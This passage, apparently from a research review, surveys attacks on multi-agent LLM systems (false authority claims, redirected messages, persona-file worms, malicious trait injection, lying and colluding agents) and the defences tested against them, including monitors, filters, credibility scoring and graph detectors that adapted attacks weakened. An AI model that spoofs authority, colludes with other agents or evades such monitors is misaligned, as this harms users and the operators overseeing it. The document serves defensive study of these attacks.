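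An operator who looked only at local success would worry more about the less harmful attack. With GLM-5.2, false claims of authority on ANP succeeded locally 97.3% of the time, but multiplying that figure by the conversion rate suggests that about 7% of tasks ended in harm. The same calculation gives about 67% for redirected messages on BCS.

The choice of model mattered less than the protocol and the class of attack. GLM-5.2 had the highest average conversion rate (87.9%), followed by MiniMax-M3 (80.2%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (76.1%). On A2A, the three models were within three percentage points of one another for every class of attack.

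Some of the A2A figures are hard to reconcile with the experiment's design. Each protocol has 50 identity pairs, and each model apparently ran every pair once, so the share of pairs completed should be a multiple of 2%, yet the paper gives 99.5% for MiniMax-M3. The researchers may have repeated or weighted some runs without saying so, but small differences between the A2A results deserve little trust.

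Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model that ran the agents also judged the less clear-cut outcomes. A model that accepts a false claim while working might accept it again while judging, which would hide some of the harm.

### Checking authority during the task

Liu and colleagues also built a guard that checks whether a participant has authority over what it is about to influence. The guard runs this check when the orchestrator selects an agent, when participants exchange messages and when an agent reuses old information. It can allow an item, restrict its use, require new proof or reject it. For example, it might let the payment agent read Harbor's answer but not treat it as approval.

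In a test on the 195 finance pairs using MiniMax-M3, the guard reduced average local success from 86.1% to 53.8% and conversion to harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the products suggests that the share of completed tasks ending in harm dropped from about 58% to about 16%.

The guard worked much better against false identities on A2A than on the other two protocols. Local success fell from 90.1% to 40.1% on A2A, but only from 90.0% to 78.7% on ANP and from 80.0% to 70.0% on BCS. Conversion on ANP was 44.4% without the guard and 42.6% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that ANP leaves more decisions to each application, which gives a guard fewer places to intervene.

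The guard also stopped some tasks from finishing. The average completion rate fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%, and for capability attacks on BCS it fell from 100% to 76.7%. The guard prevented all harm among the completed tasks in that group. These rates count pairs of runs, one harmless and one malicious, and a pair is complete only if both runs finish, so the rates do not show how often the guard would interrupt an honest user. The paper gives no figures for the time or money the guard requires.

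### Would the logs show who was responsible?

After a bad payment, the company would want to know which agent caused it. Liu and colleagues gave a language model the logs of harmful runs and asked it to name the agent responsible. With the protocols' own logs, its average F1 score was 20.0% on A2A, 0.0% on ANP and 69.0% on BCS.

The A2A logs recorded what agents had advertised and sent, but often not why the orchestrator had selected an agent or which later agent had relied on its answer. When the researchers added this information, the scores rose to 100.0% on A2A, 93.9% on ANP and 92.6% on BCS. They designed the extra records for this purpose, so ordinary systems are unlikely to have them. An operator could therefore record an attack through a false role as a simple mistake.

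### Incidents and demonstrations

The real cases that security companies have documented so far involve add-ons for personal assistants, not agent cards. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied OpenClaw's marketplace between February and May 2026 and described five malicious add-ons that had got past its screening. Three installed software that steals data, one steered users towards links that paid its publisher, and one used agents to promote a cryptocurrency token. The marketplace removed all five.

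The add-on with the paid links comes closest to a falsified role. It presented itself as an adviser that compared banks, brokerages and exchanges, but its instructions made the agent use the publisher's links in every recommendation. Unit 42 does not report how many people followed the links, and it does not describe any of the five add-ons as changing an assistant's persona files.

*From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes an OpenClaw add-on that did target those files. Its installer puts text into the files that set an assistant's personality and rules, and the text can remain after the user deletes the add-on. Its publisher calls it a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents, and VirusTotal identifies no victim. The add-on was publicly available, so it is more than a laboratory exercise, but it is not a confirmed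 attack.

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, created text that encourages an agent to pass it on to other agents, then tested it in simulated groups. Agents that saved the text in their persona file passed it to the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in an ordinary file, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026).

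The persona file may have caused this difference, because its contents enter the system prompt at the start of every session. But the agents chose where to save the text, and those that put it in their persona file may already have been more willing to spread it. Models also varied widely. Even when the researchers had placed the text in its persona file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow it, deleted it, and warned the other agent.

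The same researchers searched archived posts from Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread such text, but none that had succeeded. They also failed to create text that would spread reliably in Moltbook's conditions, and *Mind Viruses* concludes that a very powerful case outside experiments is currently very unlikely.

None of these investigations documents a confirmed case in which someone harmed users of a deployed system by falsifying an agent card or altering a persona file. The malicious card in the survey of 310 is a real attempt to influence other agents, but nobody has shown that any orchestrator followed it. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, since researchers could rarely identify the culprit from A2A's own logs, even in a sandbox where they knew an attack had taken place.

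## Is the weakness in the group or in the single model?

An attack on a group of agents may succeed only because each model would fail alone. Most experiments on altered traits and roles cannot rule this out, because they did not include the same attack on a single agent. The few available comparisons suggest that weaknesses in single models account for much of the harm, although working in a group can raise or lower it considerably.

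### Four ways a group can matter

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction between agents can play in a security failure. They recommend telling these roles apart by removing the interaction where possible and comparing the results.

| Role of the interaction | Example in the library | Result without the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | An attacker makes the coder careless, and it writes the wrong date | A lone agent with the same instructions makes the same mistake |
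| Amplified | A false notice misleads the researcher, and the other agents repeat the error | The failure still happens, but less often or with less effect |
| Created by combination | Two agents each get a harmless-looking instruction, and together they expose readers' records | The failure disappears |
| Inherently about the group | The coder and reviewer secretly agree to pass each other's work | The comparison makes no sense |

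One agent cannot collude, so a test of collusion has to keep the group and change only the relation between its members. *MADBench* came close to this, though its prompts also differed in other ways. Three liars with a shared target turned more than twice as many correct answers wrong as three liars without one. For failures that arise from combining harmless-looking pieces, Yang and colleagues point to Arif, Lou and Zheng's study of conjunctive attacks, which tested the pieces both separately and together.

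A fair removal test changes only the interaction. The lone agent needs the same model, tools, instructions and attack text as the group's members, and the same number of attempts.

Such tests are rare. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluations. Of these, 21 covered failures that a single agent could also have, but only six of those tested the attack on a single agent. Thirty-six evaluations, including some of the same 21, covered something with no single-agent equivalent, and 12 of the 36 varied the relation being studied.

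### Which trait and role studies tested a single agent?

Of the three main studies of malicious traits, only *Evil Geniuses* compares groups of agents with single models. Tian and colleagues used a hand-written attack on the system prompts of single models and of three frameworks. They tested it on their own set of 72 harmful requests, with these results.

| Model | System | Agents | Did not refuse | At least some harmful content | Fully harmful |
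|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Single model | 1 | 88.89% | 41.67% | 15.28% |
| GPT-3.5 | CAMEL | 2 | 94.44% | 34.72% | 29.17% |
| GPT-3.5 | MetaGPT | 5 | 98.61% | 47.22% | 31.94% |
| GPT-3.5 | ChatDev | 7 | 98.61% | 51.38% | 40.28% |
| GPT-4 | Single model | 1 | 61.11% | 30.55% | 20.83% |
| GPT-4 | ChatDev | 7 | 87.50% | 43.06% | 38.89% |

GPT-3.5 rarely refused even when it worked alone, so most of the groups' failure to refuse comes from the model itself. Fully harmful answers were much more common in groups, so groups seem to amplify the weakness. Tian and colleagues conclude that harm increases with the number of agents, but CAMEL's two agents produced some harmful content less often than the single model did. The frameworks also differ in their prompts and division of work, and the groups had twice as many steps in which to succeed. Running ChatDev with different numbers of agents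 and the same step limit would isolate the effect of group size.

The attack that rewrote agents' personalities did not work better on a group of agents than on a single model. It avoided refusal 97.50% of the time on GPT-3.5 alone and 93.06% of the time on ChatDev. These figures probably come from different sets of requests, since 97.50% is not a possible result with 72 requests and matches the result on the larger AdvBench set.

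Tian and colleagues also altered ChatDev's agents one at a time. Altering the chief product officer avoided refusal on 80.56% of requests, altering the programmer on 6.94%, and altering the reviewer on none. Every agent ran on the same model, so the model's obedience cannot explain the whole gap. ChatDev's agents work in sequence, so an unaltered agent near the start can give some protection against an altered programmer by ending a harmful job before the programmer receives it.

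*PsySafe*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports no matched single-agent test. The closest is AutoGPT, which is essentially a single agent scored as two. Under the combined attack, its process danger on harmless tasks was almost as high as that of CAMEL and AutoGen. A high rate therefore does not seem to require a group, though AutoGPT differs from the other frameworks in too many ways to serve as a control.

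*MASTER* also lacks a single-agent control, but its results suggest that much of the attack's success may come from weaknesses in the individual models. By the last round, a generic jailbreak designed for single models had done almost as well as the attack tailored to the group.

The starting agent's first-round response is another clue, because it comes before any other agent has worked on the harmful task. On all eight models, the group's final rate was at most four percentage points above the starting agent's rate. The generic jailbreak was an exception, with a rate of 73% for the starting agent and 92.2% for the group. The starting agent is an imperfect control, since the agents had already exchanged messages earlier in the attack.

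Zhu and colleagues could settle the question by cutting the links between the five agents and giving each one the same role, attack text and number of turns as before. If just as many agents produced harmful output, the weakness would come from the single model. If fewer did, the difference would measure how much the agents' messages to each other contributed.

Studies of rewritten roles face a similar problem. Yang and colleagues do not count *NetSafe*, *TAMAS* or *PEAR* among the six evaluations with a matched single agent, and the strongest comparison they record for each is between different arrangements of a group. *NetSafe* measures honest agents' accuracy before and after they read a liar's messages, which is good evidence that the messages caused the loss of accuracy. But the same false argument in a document might mislead a lone model just as easily. The altered orchestrator in *MADBench*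 is probably a case of inherited failure, because a single agent told to return a wrong answer could obey just as easily.

### Measuring amplification

In *MADBench*, Liu and colleagues compare groups with single agents directly, using what they call the amplification factor:

$$\text{AF} = \frac{\text{rate of the attack's effect in the group}}{\text{rate of the same effect on one agent}}.$$

A factor above 1 means the group amplified the attack, and a factor below 1 means the group weakened it. Liu and colleagues calculate the factor only for injection attacks, which alter the task, files, documents or tool descriptions that agents read. They do not calculate it for rewritten roles, so it gives no direct evidence about trait injection.

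Debate reduced the harm from fabricated documents. An attacker who planted them changed 60.38% of the group's correct answers to factual questions to wrong ones, which was 74% of the rate for a single agent. One question asked which American physicist had won the 2022 Nobel Prize. Three of the five agents had fabricated documents naming John Clarke, and the other two correctly answered John Clauser. The orchestrator chose Clauser as the better-supported answer, while a single agent with the fabricated documents answered Clarke.

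Debate contributed little in this example, since no agent changed its answer. The group did better because the attacker had tampered with only three of its five databases, so two agents still had reliable evidence. The single agent had no untouched copy. Tampering with all five databases would show whether debate itself helps.

Groups did worse than single agents on 56 office, travel and banking tasks in which the attacker hid instructions in a file or email. The table gives the share of runs with an unauthorised action. The single-agent rates are the group's rates divided by the published factors.

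| Attacker's aim | Single agent | Group | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | 21.4% | 37.5% | 1.75 |
| Higher cost | 23.2% | 69.6% | 3.00 |
| Unauthorised read | 50.0% | 96.4% | 1.93 |
| Unauthorised write | 64.3% | 78.6% | 1.22 |

In one banking task, the user asked only for a change of address, but the hidden text directed the agents to an unrelated bill. A single agent read the bill and paid nothing. In the group, two of the five agents at first recommended paying it. After one round of debate, all five did, and the orchestrator sent the money. Debate spread the mistake, but two agents had made it before reading any other agent's report, so a lone agent might also have paid in some runs.

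A group also has more chances to go wrong. If a lone agent oversteps with probability $p$, at least one of five unconnected agents does so with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^5,$$

provided that their errors are independent. For unauthorised reads, where $p$ is 50%, this gives 97%, almost the same as the group's actual rate. For attacks on cost it gives 73%, slightly above the actual rate. Five agents that never communicated could therefore have produced both results. Agents running on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, however, which would lower the expected rate and leave more for debate to explain. Running the five agents without the debate round would separate the two effects.

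The factor has other weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues count wrong answers, they exclude questions the system gets wrong without an attack, but they make no similar correction for unauthorised actions. With fabricated documents meant to cause a wrong answer, the group took unauthorised actions in 36% of runs and the single agent in none, so the factor is infinite. Some of those actions may just be the orchestrator creating files that nobody requested. If a single agent takes unauthorised actions on every task, the factor cannot exceed 1, whatever the group does.

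There is also no reason to expect the same factor for every group. In Hagag and colleagues' browser tests, GPT-4o's completion rates in groups ranged from 0.3 to 3.8 times its rate alone, depending on how the designers arranged the agents.

### Definitions, judges and samples

Whether a group seems to make things worse can depend on how success is defined. In the GPT-3.5 results from Tian and colleagues, ChatDev's success rate is 1.11 times the single model's if success means avoiding refusal, and 2.64 times if it means a fully harmful answer. The first ratio is smaller partly because the single model already avoided refusal 88.89% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

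Definitions also differ between studies, so the share of harmful agents in *MASTER* cannot be compared with either danger rate in *PsySafe*. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether a success rate counts agents, messages or whole runs, and exactly which event counts as success. They add that a whole-run rate does not show whether a failed attack stopped at the first agent or spread through several before something stopped it.

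Most of these studies also rely on LLM judges, and the human checks they report cover different things. In *TAMAS* and *ORBIT*, people checked samples of individual verdicts. In *PsySafe*, the human evaluator's danger rates were 0 to 5 percentage points higher than the judge's. Because this check compares totals, errors in opposite directions could cancel out. The evaluator also found that the judge had marked some hazardous output as safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo was both the judge and, in most tests, the model behind the agents, so it may have missed the same dangers in both roles.

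The user study in *MASTER* covered role consistency and cooperation, but not the judge's decisions about harmful output. The judge's instructions also reserve high cooperation scores for answers that name specific colleagues. Unlike the version without layout information, the full attack tells agents who their neighbours are. Much of the 46-point difference in cooperation between the two could therefore come from agents repeating names that the attacker gave them. *MADBench* depends less on a judge's opinion, since it compares answers with a reference and actions with a list of permitted actions.

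Small samples make modest group effects hard to detect. In the results from Tian and colleagues, each request accounts for 1.4 percentage points of a rate, and CAMEL and MetaGPT differ by only two fully harmful answers. On *MADBench*'s 56 workspace tasks, wrong results increase by nine tasks and unauthorised writes by eight.

*MADBench*'s amplification factors also all come from an older model, GPT-4o. A newer model could change both the group's failure rate and the single agent's, so these factors may not carry over. When a model rarely fails alone, chance can also strongly affect the ratio of the two rates. In Hagag and colleagues' desktop tests of GPT-5.4, a difference of only two tasks between the single agent and the worst group gives a factor of 1.4.

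## Which defences have been tested, and how well do they work?

Researchers have tested defences that repair an agent's role text, watch what it does, reduce its influence on other agents, or give one agent authority over safety. Several sharply reduced the success rate of a known attack, in one case from 77.1% to 6.5%. However, few tests included an attacker who adapted to the defence, and few measured how much the defence interfered with ordinary work.

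### Protecting the role text

In *PsySafe*, Zhang and colleagues tested four defences against their combined attack on the user's input and the system prompts. Two defences filtered the user's input, one with GPT-4 and the other with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text. In the other two, a "doctor" agent rewrote corrupted system prompts and a "police" agent criticised dangerous output. The tests used AutoGen with GPT-3.5 on the smaller task set.

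| Defence | Process danger, harmless tasks | Joint danger, harmless, round 1 | Joint danger, harmless, round 3 | Process danger, dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4 filter | 83.3% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard filter | 98.3% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 49.2% |
| Police agent | 100.0% | 41.6% | 15.0% | 98.4% |
| Doctor agent | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.2% |

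Used as filters, GPT-4 flagged 16.7% of the attacks on harmless tasks and Llama Guard flagged 1.6%. GPT-4 flagged 95.0% of the attacks on dangerous tasks, although these contained the same kind of traits. It therefore seems to have reacted much more to the dangerous request and the text that disguised it than to the traits. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to the GPT-4 filter, detection on dangerous tasks fell to 6.2%.

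In the doctor defence, each agent takes the dark triad test before it acts. If an agent's score is too high, the doctor receives the score and the agent's system prompt, and writes a new prompt. The agent then retakes the test, and this repeats until the score is low enough.

The doctor undid the changes to the system prompts but left the user's input alone. In a separate test, attack text placed only in the user's input produced process danger of 100% on harmless tasks. With the doctor, process danger was 21.6%, so the rewritten prompts probably also helped the agents resist the malicious text in the input.

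The doctor may also interfere with healthy agents. Zhang and colleagues set the test to fail agents that score above 20 on a scale from 12 to 108, but AutoGen's agents averaged about 33 on harmless tasks with no attack. Many healthy agents would therefore have their prompts rewritten. The experiment measured danger and test scores, but not whether the treated agents still did their jobs well. In the library, a doctor might make the reviewer safe but also remove the fussiness that makes it a good reviewer.

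A simpler defence would be to restrict who can edit the role files and restore them from a trusted copy. This would remove unauthorised changes without a personality test, but it would not stop malicious text in the user's input. Comparing the doctor with a restored copy would show how much the doctor's rewriting adds.

In *MASTER*, Zhu and colleagues tested three defences on GPT-4o against their own attack, in which the attacker is an ordinary user. In one defence, a language model identifies the system's field of work before deployment, and the operator adds warnings about that field's typical risks to every agent's system prompt.

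| Defence | What the rate counts | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harmful output | 19.7% | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| Precautions before deployment | Harmful output | 6.1% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Monitoring weighted by importance | Harmful output | 6.6% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| Leak detection | Leaked role information | 0.0% | 2.8% | 8.6% |

The precautions gave the lowest rate of harmful output in every round shown, and they seem to have limited its spread. In round one, only the starting agent was active, so a rate of 6.1% means that it produced harmful output in about 30% of runs. By round eight, all five agents were active, but the rate had barely changed.

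This test favoured the defence, because the attack and the precautions used the same classifier to sort systems into seven fields. The field then guided both the attack's traits and the precautions' warnings. The results therefore show how well the precautions work when an operator anticipates the kind of attack. An unexpected attack might be harder to stop. Of the three defences, the precautions use the fewest resources, because they need no extra agents while the system runs.

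Leak detection protects information about the agents' roles. A language model checks each response for leaked system prompts and adds a warning to an agent's next input if it finds a leak. The final leak rate of 8.6% cannot be compared with the 6.5% and 9.0% rates for harmful output. The leak rates are consistent with a sample of only about 35, such as the agents in seven five-agent systems. Even perfect leak detection might not reduce harm much, because the attack's success hardly depended on this information.

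### Watching what the agents do

The police agent can respond only after an agent has done something dangerous, so process danger stayed at 100%. Its criticism had more effect as the conversation went on. Joint danger on harmless tasks fell by about eight percentage points in the first round and by 30 points in the third, from 45.0% to 15.0%. Such an agent could be useful if the group discusses its work before acting, but it would respond too late if an agent's first action were to send a payment.

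Zhu and colleagues' monitoring defence also works by issuing warnings. A language model ranks the agents by importance, based on their roles and positions in the layout, and a monitoring agent checks the important ones more often. Harmful output reached 13.8% in round three and fell to 9.0% by round eight, which is consistent with some harmful messages spreading before the warnings took effect.

Focusing monitoring on important agents fits the evidence that altering the final decision-maker or a well-connected agent does the most damage. But the comparison doesn't include a version that monitors all agents equally, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from ranking the agents or just from having a monitor.

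### Giving unreliable agents less influence

A group can also protect itself by learning which agents to trust. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. The agents answer a question, and a coordinator combines their answers, giving more weight to agents with higher scores. A judge then assigns a reward $r$ to the final answer, from −1 for a misleading answer to 1 for a good one. It also estimates each agent's contribution $c_i$ to that answer. Each agent's credibility $C_i$ then changes according to

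$$C_i^{\text{new}} = C_i^{\text{old}}(1 + \eta\, c_i\, r),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which controls how quickly scores change.

Suppose three of the library's agents answer two questions about opening hours, and one of the agents is lying. The learning rate is 0.5. The group gets the first question wrong ($r = -1$), mainly because of the liar, and the second right ($r = 1$).

| Agent | Starting score | Contribution to wrong answer | New score | Contribution to right answer | Final score |
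|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent A | 0.500 | 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.4 | 0.510 |
| Honest agent B | 0.500 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.594 |
| Liar | 0.500 | 0.6 | 0.350 | 0.1 | 0.368 |

After the first question, the liar's score is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.6) = 0.35$. After both questions, its share of total credibility has fallen from a third to a quarter. Honest agent A also lost credibility on the first question, perhaps because it repeated what the liar told it.

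Credibility scores take longer to protect a group in which most agents are lying. In a weighted vote, three liars who agree will outvote two honest agents until each honest agent has more than 1.5 times the credibility of each liar.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this situation with two honest agents and three adversaries, using three small open models and GPT-4o mini as the judge. With Qwen2.5 7B and randomly chosen links, giving the coordinator scores raised accuracy on school mathematics from 65% to 75.5%. Across the main tests, the effect of the scores ranged from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 51.

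Simple majority voting did even better on the mathematics problems, although most of the agents were adversaries. Some adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion, so they did not always vote together. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the judge also made mistakes when estimating contributions to long chains of reasoning, which corrupted the scores.

Credibility scoring kept accuracy within two percentage points of 31% on multiple-choice questions about mathematics and statistics, with anywhere from one to four adversaries among the five agents. The same methods without scores never exceeded 24%. But guessing would get about 25% of four-option questions right, so even the group with scoring was not very useful.

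Credibility scoring also depends heavily on the judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reduced Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics by 54%. GPT-4o mini also performed poorly as a judge on 50 programming problems. A single agent solved 32% of them before any discussion, but the group solved 16% after discussion in a chain, with or without credibility scoring. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that an operator with a judge good enough to fix this might do better to give that judge the task directly.

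### Cutting off suspect agents

Graph-based detectors use the pattern of messages between agents to identify compromised ones. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converts each agent's responses and messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network, a model that describes each agent partly through its neighbours, then estimates the probability that the agent is compromised. The researchers train it on conversations with known attackers.

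If the detector flags agent $i$ after a round of discussion, the system removes all of that agent's outgoing links. In the adjacency matrix, this sets $A_{ij}$ to 0 for every $j$. The agent can still receive messages, but it can no longer influence the others directly.

The table shows results for common-sense questions in a star layout, with some agents instructed to spread false information. Each rate is the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers, so it includes ordinary mistakes.

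| Model | At the start | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.1% | 48.8% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28.6% | 41.0% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.9% | 55.6% | 34.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.0% | 56.9% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.7% | 74.4% | 29.1% |

G-Safeguard prevented most of the spread in these tests, bringing the final rate close to the starting one. It worked on all five models even though Wang and colleagues had trained it only on conversations between GPT-4o mini agents. After training on groups of eight agents, it also reduced the final rate in a group of 65 from 50.8% to 11.5%, and in a group of 80 from 22.8% to 2.2%.

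The defence was less reliable against attacks through tools. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate of bad behaviour was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with the defence than without it in all four layouts that Wang and colleagues tested. With DeepSeek-V3, the defence reduced the rate from 67.9% to 25.0% in a star layout but had no effect in a chain. The defence may have failed because the detector sometimes cut off honest agents whose messages would have helped, but the published rates are not enough to confirm this.

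Wang and colleagues also report that G-Safeguard identified attackers with over 80% accuracy in CAMEL. If this is the share of all agents classified correctly, it is hard to interpret without knowing how many were attackers. When one agent in five is compromised, a detector that flags no agents is also 80% accurate. An operator would need separate rates for missed attackers and for harmless agents wrongly flagged.

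Isolating a suspect agent disrupts the system when that agent has an important job. If the detector flagged the library's orchestrator, no page would reach the librarian. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and adds that detectors like G-Safeguard act only after harmful output has appeared. By then, an agent may already have leaked a password, and isolating the agent would not undo the leak.

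SAIGuard instead checks each message before delivery. It simulates how the message might affect the recipient and the rest of the group, then measures how poorly the result fits a model of normal communication. It flags the message if this error exceeds

$$\tau = m + 1.4826\,k \times \text{MAD},$$

where $m$ is the median error in normal runs, MAD is the median distance of those errors from $m$, and $k$ controls how sensitive the check is. With a median of 10, a MAD of 2 and $k = 3$, the threshold is about 18.9. A lower $k$ would catch more attacks but also stop more honest messages.

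SAIGuard blocks flagged messages that come from outside the group. If someone has tampered with a message between two honest agents, it has the sender write the message again, which keeps both agents in the group. This helps only if the sender is trustworthy, so it suits tampered messages better than agents with changed roles. Shi and colleagues report that SAIGuard made attacks less successful while keeping the group useful, and that it did better than defences that isolate agents.

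Two other successors, *INFA-Guard* (2026) and *PropGuard* (2026), follow more closely how malicious influence spreads through collaboration. *INFA-Guard* distinguishes agents that the attacker compromised directly from those that other agents have influenced. If an apparently healthy agent suddenly looks more suspicious, *INFA-Guard* searches among that agent's neighbours for the source.

Tests of these detectors may not show how they would behave in ordinary use. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that evaluations of earlier detectors such as G-Safeguard have focused on malicious agents rather than harmless failures, such as relying on out-of-date information. If the library's researcher relied on last year's notice by mistake, a detector might take the researcher for a liar and cut it off.

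### Putting one agent in charge of safety

The Agent-Canary-Mas guard and checks on agent cards both test whether an agent has the authority it claims. Operators can also use authority as a defence by making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole product. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of defences that give an agent this kind of explicit role.

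The best evidence on such roles comes from teams with no attacker. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but the data made it impossible to do both.

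Teams often missed more cases than a single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's average detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. With the two weakest models, the gap was five points or less.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the estimated gain from each change in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team and averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of that gain disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

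| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team | Share of gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with both specification and lead | 31.8 points | 62% |

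Naming a safety lead helped because someone then checked the whole product. The lead was one of the coders and had the authority to change any file, including other agents' work. In ordinary teams, agents tended to stay within their own assignments, even when they saw a problem. The written specification seems instead to have made each agent more cautious in its own part.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety wasn't enough either, nor was having coders report their concerns to the manager. In *PsySafe*, however, a police agent's criticism did reduce joint danger. The two experiments differ in their models, tasks and measures, but the comparison suggests that criticism from colleagues is not a dependable substitute for someone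 with the power to fix a problem.

Results were weaker on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents was only 3 to 17 points. A safety lead alone helped inconsistently, but combining it with a specification brought four of the five models within a few points of the single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

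A safety lead might also help a team under attack, for example by finding malicious code from a compromised coder. But an attacker who altered the lead could change every file, so another agent would need to check the lead's work before it took effect, as with the trading team's risk manager.

### What does a complete defence have to show?

Yang and colleagues say that a claim about a defence should specify five things: the harm and route of attack the defence is meant to stop, what it can observe, what it can change and when, which parts of the system must remain trustworthy, and what can be repaired if the attack gets through. The table lists the last two for each of the main defences, along with the defence's effect on ordinary work and whether researchers tried an adapted attack.

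| Defence | What must stay trustworthy | Effect on ordinary work | Adapted attack tested? | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The filter and its position at the input | False alarms not measured | Yes, on GPT-4 | Nothing that has already passed it |
| Doctor agent | The doctor and the personality test | Not measured, but may rewrite healthy prompts | No | Altered system prompts |
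| Police agent or monitor | The supervising agent | Not measured | No | Later behaviour, but not completed actions |
| Precautions before deployment | The agents' system prompts | Not measured, but no extra agents to run | No | Nothing, since it only prevents |
| Credibility scoring | The judge and the coordinator | Two extra calls to the judge per round | No | Future influence, but not past answers |
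| G-Safeguard | The message records, detector and router | Loses the work of flagged agents | No | Further spread, but not errors already accepted |
| Safety lead | The lead and its access to every file | More cautious results, at higher treatment costs in the sepsis task | No attacker at all | Faulty work before delivery |

The most serious gap is that few defences have been tested against attacks adapted to them. The security reviewer that Bowers and colleagues tested and the GPT-4 filter both faced such attacks, and both became much less effective. These two cases cannot show how the other defences would fare, but they are a good reason not to treat success against a fixed attack as a guarantee.

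Blocking one route may also leave another open. For example, a filter on the librarian's request would not stop a false notice that the researcher reads on the web. Combining defences could cover more routes, but they would need testing together, because one defence's warnings might interfere with another defence or slow the group down.

Yang and colleagues say that recovery has received less attention than prevention and containment. Jing and colleagues note that undoing an attack is much harder when agents share memory. Suppose the library's detector cuts off a researcher that has supplied a false opening date. The date may still be in the planner's notes, the shared memory and the published page. The library would have to find and correct each copy, withdraw any access the researcher had passed on, and check the page against the original notices.
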